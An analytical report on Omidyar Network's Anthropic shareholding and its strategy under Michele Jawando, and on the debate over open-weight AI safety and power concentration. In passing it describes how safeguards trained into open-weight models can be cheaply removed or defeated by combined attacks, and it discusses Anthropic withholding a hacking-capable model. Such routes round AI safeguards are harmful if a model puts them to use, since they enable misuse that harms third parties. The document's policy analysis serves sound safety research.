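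Omidyar Network (2024) said that it had bought "just under 50,000 shares" alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. That figure must be Omidyar Network's part alone, though the wording could also mean the total for all three. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* gives the combined purchase as just under 250,000 shares for $7.5 million, or about $30 a share. Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million of this, enough for about 50,000 shares.

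The seller was FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had invested early in Anthropic and whose administrators were raising money to repay its customers. The three foundations bought less than 1% of the shares in an $884 million sale, and none of their money went to Anthropic.

Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar Network's chief executive, gave transparency, accountability and safety as reasons for the purchase. The organisation also liked Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, and the fact that 1,000 Americans had contributed to the written principles that guide Claude. It hoped that investors who shared the company's mission would help protect it. Open weights were not among the reasons. Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that the main request was for workers to have a say when companies adopt AI.

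The foundations had little power to press for any of this. They bought the shares without side agreements on social purpose, and the stake gave them no specific governance or voting rights, as Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón noted in ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*. Resner and Negrón still hoped the foundations could have more influence than their stake suggested. Kubzansky was more cautious, saying, "We're under no illusions." A couple of other foundations had pulled out because they doubted the investment would do any good.

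Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). ZeroHedge estimated that Omidyar Network's holding was worth over $55 million at the opening, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026). That implies almost 500,000 shares, so Anthropic has probably split each of its original shares into ten. At the closing price, the holding would be worth about $48 million, or 32 times what Omidyar Network paid.

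It is not clear whether Omidyar Network still owns all of the shares. The $55 million estimate assumes that it held them on the first day of trading. Early investors often can't sell for weeks or months after a listing, so a sale by early December would be surprising.

The stake conflicts with funding openness because Omidyar Network gains when Anthropic's closed models do well, and free open-weight models compete with them. The holding is now worth more than the $30 million the organisation first committed to generative AI. Shivkumar works on both the investment and the openness funding. Nothing suggests that the conflict has changed any grant, but an organisation that lobbies governments on open models should tell them that it owns shares in a closed-model developer.

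Similar questions have come up in journalism. ZeroHedge reported that a *New York Times* columnist received $50,000 through an Omidyar Network residency before writing about Anthropic on the day it priced its shares, and that the column did not disclose the payment. Omidyar Network said its resident journalists have full editorial independence, and 凤凰网 noted that there was no direct evidence of interference.

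There is also a good case that the investment complements the grants. The money went to FTX's estate, so it did not finance closed models, and another buyer would almost certainly have taken the shares. Omidyar Network never said that every AI system must be open, and it can reasonably want closed developers to be well governed while it funds alternatives to them. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, published a few months before the listing, includes a better view of the industry and a large gain among the benefits to the foundations.

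The gain may matter most. ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs* estimates that the Nathan Cummings Foundation's $1 million stake could return at least three times the foundation's annual giving. Before any tax, $48 million would cover more than 230 Omidyar Network awards of recent average size. If Omidyar Network spent some of that on open datasets or public AI, a closed-model company's success would help fund open alternatives, but it has not promised to do this.

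On balance, the purchase looks like a good financial investment, but the case that it gave the foundations influence over Anthropic looks weak. ImpactAlpha, which has received sponsorship from both Omidyar Network and Ford, does not report any change that Anthropic made at the foundations' request. The foundations recognised that their reputation might give Anthropic credibility it did not deserve. They said they would sell if the company failed to live up to its values, but did not say what would count as failure.

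### Strategy under Michele Jawando

Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive who joined Omidyar Network in 2021, succeeded Kubzansky as chief executive in 2026. Omidyar Network (2026) describes her as a "central architect" of its existing strategy, so a sharp change of direction seems unlikely.

Her stated priorities are mostly about who has influence over AI. In Action News Jax's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026), an Associated Press report from March, Jawando said Omidyar Network would consult underrepresented communities more, try to influence state legislatures, and support research that benefits ordinary people. It would also look for responsible ways to build data centres and keep funding groups that campaign for regulation, despite President Trump's executive order against state AI rules. One of its partners, the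 Model Alliance, championed a New York law that requires fashion workers' consent before anyone makes digital replicas of them.

The report does not mention open-source software or open models. This omission is weak evidence of a retreat from them, because the report is one news article from an agency that receives money from Omidyar Network for its AI coverage. Omidyar Network's biography of Jawando, *Michele L. Jawando*, lists open-source systems among the subjects she works on. But her priorities could be met without releasing any datasets or models, so Shivkumar may have to show how open AI serves them. His international work may be harder to justify, because Omidyar Network now concentrates on the United States, while CoDevelop and the proposed public AI fund are global.

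Jawando also co-chairs the coalition of funders that has committed $500 million to AI in the public interest. The pooled money could fund larger projects than Omidyar Network could afford alone, though Kubzansky said technology companies would always outspend philanthropy. Kubzansky is now setting up an investor network and a fund for technologies such as algorithm auditing and deepfake detection, so some of the for-profit investing in responsible AI that he championed at Omidyar Network may move elsewhere.

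## Does openness make AI safer and spread power?

There is no known public statement by Shivkumar on AI safety or on who should control AI. He was on the programme of an OpenForum Europe summit in 2023 and a Project Liberty summit in November 2024, but there seems to be no record of his remarks at either. His 2023 comment on the safety of open source, in the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement, was about ordinary software. This section therefore relies on two texts he helped write, the 2022 article on open software and the 2024 paper on AI.

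### From source code to weights

The 2022 article on Omidyar Network's site quotes a claim that transparency brings more scrutiny, and so fewer overlooked security flaws. For software, this depends on outsiders being able to read the code, someone competent reading it, and users installing the fix. Even when code is open, competent readers are often missing. Heartbleed and the Log4j flaw were both in code that anyone could read.

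Researchers who have a model's weights can run experiments on them, though nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025; Shivkumar is not an author), which reports on the second Columbia Convening, gives the example of Gemma Scope, a set of published tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. Even partial access helps, because a tester who can see the probabilities behind a safety filter's decisions can calculate standard measures of its accuracy, which is impossible if the service returns only a verdict.

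Scrutiny therefore carries over to AI in a weaker form. Outsiders can learn a lot about how a model behaves, but they rarely find a single faulty part to correct. Developers can also allow some of this work without a public release by giving vetted researchers special access to a closed model, though they then choose their own examiners.

Fixing flaws after release works less well for open models than for open-source software. A flaw in ordinary software usually endangers the people who run it, so they have good reason to install the fix, as a hospital would with a vulnerable copy of Log4j. But someone who downloaded a model to commit fraud has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses to help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them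 back afterward. Basdevant and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards its developer trained into it.

Accidental faults are different because the user and the developer both want them fixed. François and colleagues describe medical transcription tools that added racial comments and imaginary treatments to patients' records. A hospital that learned of such a fault would want to switch to a corrected model. Running its own copy would also protect it from unannounced changes by the developer.

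The people and tools needed to do the checking are also in short supply. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. They accept that open weights allow more open research and testing, but found little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. François and colleagues found no open benchmark for testing a model's safety for children, partly because the law restricts who may handle abusive material. Most of the content filters they reviewed were for English text.

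Casper and colleagues conclude that openness matters for research, methods and evaluations as well as for weights. This fits the 2022 article's case for paying maintainers, because publishing a model lets people examine it, but someone still has to pay them to do so.

### Whole systems and marginal risk

Basdevant and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system in which people use a model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email from a bank. The model cannot distinguish the bank's request from a fraudster's, and the finished email may be identical in both cases. An email provider that sees thousands of copies going out from a new account is better placed to stop the fraud.

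This argument gives good reason to build defences outside the model, but it does little to show that releasing weights is safe. A company that offers a closed model can filter requests and watch for abuse across its whole service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model builds their own system around it and can leave out the filters. Defences that don't depend on the user's cooperation, such as the email provider's, still work.

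The 2024 paper also uses the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology allow. Sayash Kapoor, one of Shivkumar's co-authors, had worked with Rishi Bommasani and others to develop a way to assess it. An assessor specifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open weights add to the risk, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

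For fraudulent email, the assessor would start with how many scams people already receive and how many the filters catch. If criminals can already write convincing messages with closed chatbots, another open model may add little risk. Kapoor and his colleagues reviewed earlier studies of open-model risk and found the evidence lacking in many cases. Their criticism was fair, but it did not show that the risk was low, and it concerned the models of early 2024.

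The choice of baseline can also distort the result. If a closed model can do something dangerous but refuses almost everyone who asks, an open model should be compared with the help a malicious user could actually get from the closed one, which may be very little. The baseline rises with each release, so an assessor who looked at ten releases separately could approve them all for adding little risk, even if together they added a lot. Basdevant and colleagues list how to estimate marginal risk as an open question.

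François and colleagues reply that the debate about openness has focused too much on malicious people. They argue that many of today's most pressing risks come from careless use, premature deployment and the mistakes of well-meaning developers, and that open tools can help with these. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, which builds and maintains free safety software. These priorities resemble those of Shivkumar's employer, which Axios described as trying to find a course between "AI hype and AI hysteria".

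The proceedings mainly cover unintended harm and misuse by people with little skill. They mostly leave deliberate attacks by motivated, experienced adversaries for later work. That is reasonable in a guide for developers, but opponents of releasing the most advanced models worry most about these adversaries, so the proceedings do little to answer their objection.

François and colleagues offer an analogy with security software. They quote officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who say most security experts think open tools help defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers will often get hold of them anyway. The analogy works for AI only if attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere, and an assessment of marginal risk has to establish whether they could.

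### Safeguards that last after release

EleutherAI, one of the organisations in Shivkumar's portfolio, has worked on the problem of removable safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. For some of them, they first removed documents on areas of biology that could also help someone make a weapon.

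A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents and flagged the rest. In the stricter version, the team discarded all the flagged documents, while in the other, a small AI classifier reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, over as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). This was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. EleutherAI's companion post, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that the usual safeguards only suppress what a model has learned, and can plausibly work only when people use the model through a service that the developer monitors.

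A filtered model could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Other safeguards helped with this, but no defence the team tested withstood attacks that combined several approaches. The models were small, and the test used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results may not apply to a leading model.

This is still some of the best evidence that open-weight models can be made safer, and it is useful partly because the work is open. The team released the models, the training data and the filtering code, so others can check the findings or try to defeat the safeguard. Outsiders could not check a closed developer's statement that it had filtered its own data in the same way.

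Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. Most people would find a model useful even if it knew little about dangerous pathogens. Skill at attacking software is harder to leave out because it overlaps with skill at writing and repairing software, which is one of the main things people want from a model.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

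On this evidence, publishing the weights that April would have been hard to justify. Few attackers could have got the same ability elsewhere, so the marginal risk was probably high. Publishing would also have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day, whereas restricted access gave some defenders a head start. Defenders need that time because an attacker needs only one unpatched system, while a hospital has to wait for each fix and then install it.

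In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This supports the view of Basdevant and colleagues that safety depends on the whole system. But a developer cannot impose this protection on people who run their own copies. The 2024 paper lists gradual release among possible safeguards, so someone could accept the paper and still approve of how Anthropic handled Mythos.

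Restricting a model may only delay the spread of its abilities. An update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review by international experts, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025 and said the gap had shortened. If that holds for hacking, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear by about April 2027, whatever Anthropic does. That makes the 2022 article's proposal to pay for audits and maintenance of open-source software more urgent, and repairs made before then will protect people from both open and closed models.

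Some supporters of openness think the danger is exaggerated. At the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, Yann LeCun, another of Shivkumar's co-authors, said fears about cyberattacks and bioweapons were "very, very widely overstated". He compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. The comparison is weak for hacking, because an AI agent can carry out an attack rather than only explain it, as a book does. Epoch AI's findings also make it hard to dismiss the risk entirely.

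Another objection is that one company should not make such decisions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes of a decision that Anthropic later reversed: "they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but says that good intentions do not replace a system of governance. The same objection applies to Mythos, because Anthropic decided who could use the model to protect themselves and everyone else had to wait.

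But a company that publishes a model's weights also decides for everyone, and nobody can reverse that decision. Konwinski's complaint therefore supports outside oversight of releases more than it supports releasing more models.

### From open models to dispersed power

*The Open Road* warned about a web left to a few states and corporations when discussing open software, and Shivkumar's employer, Omidyar Network, has since said something similar about AI. *Open AI saga raises important questions about the future of generative AI*, its response to the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023, called for power over AI to rest with "the many, not the few". One remedy it suggested, which a closed developer could adopt without opening its models, was for AI companies' boards to disclose their safety commitments and for civil society to audit them.

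The case for openness as a remedy is that it gives customers more suppliers to choose from. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies and public bodies can offer services based on it without training their own models. A dominant company that raises its prices or imposes unpopular terms will then lose some customers, so it has less control over how people use AI.

The early steps of the argument are sound. A city with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes out of business, changes its terms or comes under political pressure. Nobody can recall a released model, which is a serious problem for safety but an advantage here. François and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models were good enough for most uses, so cities have a real choice of supplier.

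Computing costs weaken the later steps. Basdevant and colleagues concede that even adapting a large model to a specialized field can take substantial investment in chips. A new company that uses an open-weight model may avoid the cost of training but still have to rent computers from one of a few large cloud providers. Customers then have another supplier, but much of their money may still go to the same companies.

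Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) go further in *Open (For Business)*, arguing that "open" is often more of an aspiration or a marketing term than a technical description. In a later version, they look at the data, labour, software frameworks and computing power behind AI as well as the models. They accept that the most open systems allow some oversight and let people experiment with and build on existing models. But they find that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power, and that companies often use the language of openness in ways that increase it.

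The history of software gives some support to both sides. LeCun pointed out that internet companies in the 1990s bought expensive proprietary machines and operating systems, which cheap hardware and open-source software then replaced. He expects AI to go the same way. But large technology companies also built dominant services on that free software, which Widder and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt that openness will spread power in AI. Whittaker (2026) grants that open-source licences arguably did decentralise power in software, but she objects to the "narrative arbitrage" of assuming that AI gets the same benefits by being called open source.

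The current market doesn't fully fit either account. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best-known Chinese developers. They give people around the world an alternative to American services, which reduces the American companies' control. But users of the best open models now depend on a few large companies in one country for the next version, and any of those companies could stop publishing its weights.

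The months-long delay matters more for some uses than others. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters will hardly notice it. In hacking or scientific research, the organisation with the best model may gain a lasting advantage before anyone else catches up. Open weights have therefore spread the power to use and adapt AI much more than the power to decide what the most advanced models can do and who gets them first.

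Chatham House, a British think tank, published an article arguing that concentrated power is a fundamental AI risk and that only wider access to the technology can reduce it. The word "only" goes too far, because regulators can act against dominant companies whether or not those companies release their models. The same article cites a report by the UK's competition regulator.

### Public AI and shared training

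Supporters of public AI accept much of this criticism and want governments and philanthropies to pay for what openness alone doesn't provide. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who opened the day on AI at Open Source Week, said openness counters concentration but "access is not the same as capability". Countries also need skills, computing power and local companies that can use the models. Gill mentioned a possible global fund to help more than 90 countries at risk of falling behind.

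Ayah Bdeir, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, became chief executive of Current AI in January 2026. Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief* describes Current AI as a partnership of governments, foundations and private funders that aims to build public interest AI at scale. Martin Tisné, whose input the paper acknowledges, founded the partnership, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*.

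LeCun's proposal, Project Tapestry, is closer to a research commons. Universities, companies and governments would train one shared model, each on its own computers and data. They would exchange updates to the model's weights but keep the data private. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to local languages and needs. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

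Sharing the work would address the cost problem, since no participant would have to pay for the whole model. LeCun admitted that the models individual countries have built so far are "good" but "not great", and believes that a joint effort could overtake closed models, though this is unproven. The participants would have to agree on what to build and keep paying for new versions, while competing with companies that spend heavily and each have a single management. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are also taking part, and they sell chips to closed developers too, so a successful project might do little to reduce the power of hardware companies.

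A shared model that did reach the frontier would raise the same safety problem as Mythos. Its owners would have to decide whether to publish weights they could never recall. But a public body could first run its most capable model as a monitored service, give independent researchers deeper access, and release the weights once the marginal risk had fallen. EleutherAI regards AI as promising and potentially dangerous, and objects to leaving decisions about its future to the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. Such a public service would meet that objection without requiring every model to be open.

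It would also give governments more control over AI, and *The Open Road* warned about states as well as corporations. A government that ran the main AI service could use it to monitor citizens or favour its own views. Open weights would then be a useful safeguard against the state, because people could keep running a model the government no longer wanted them to have.
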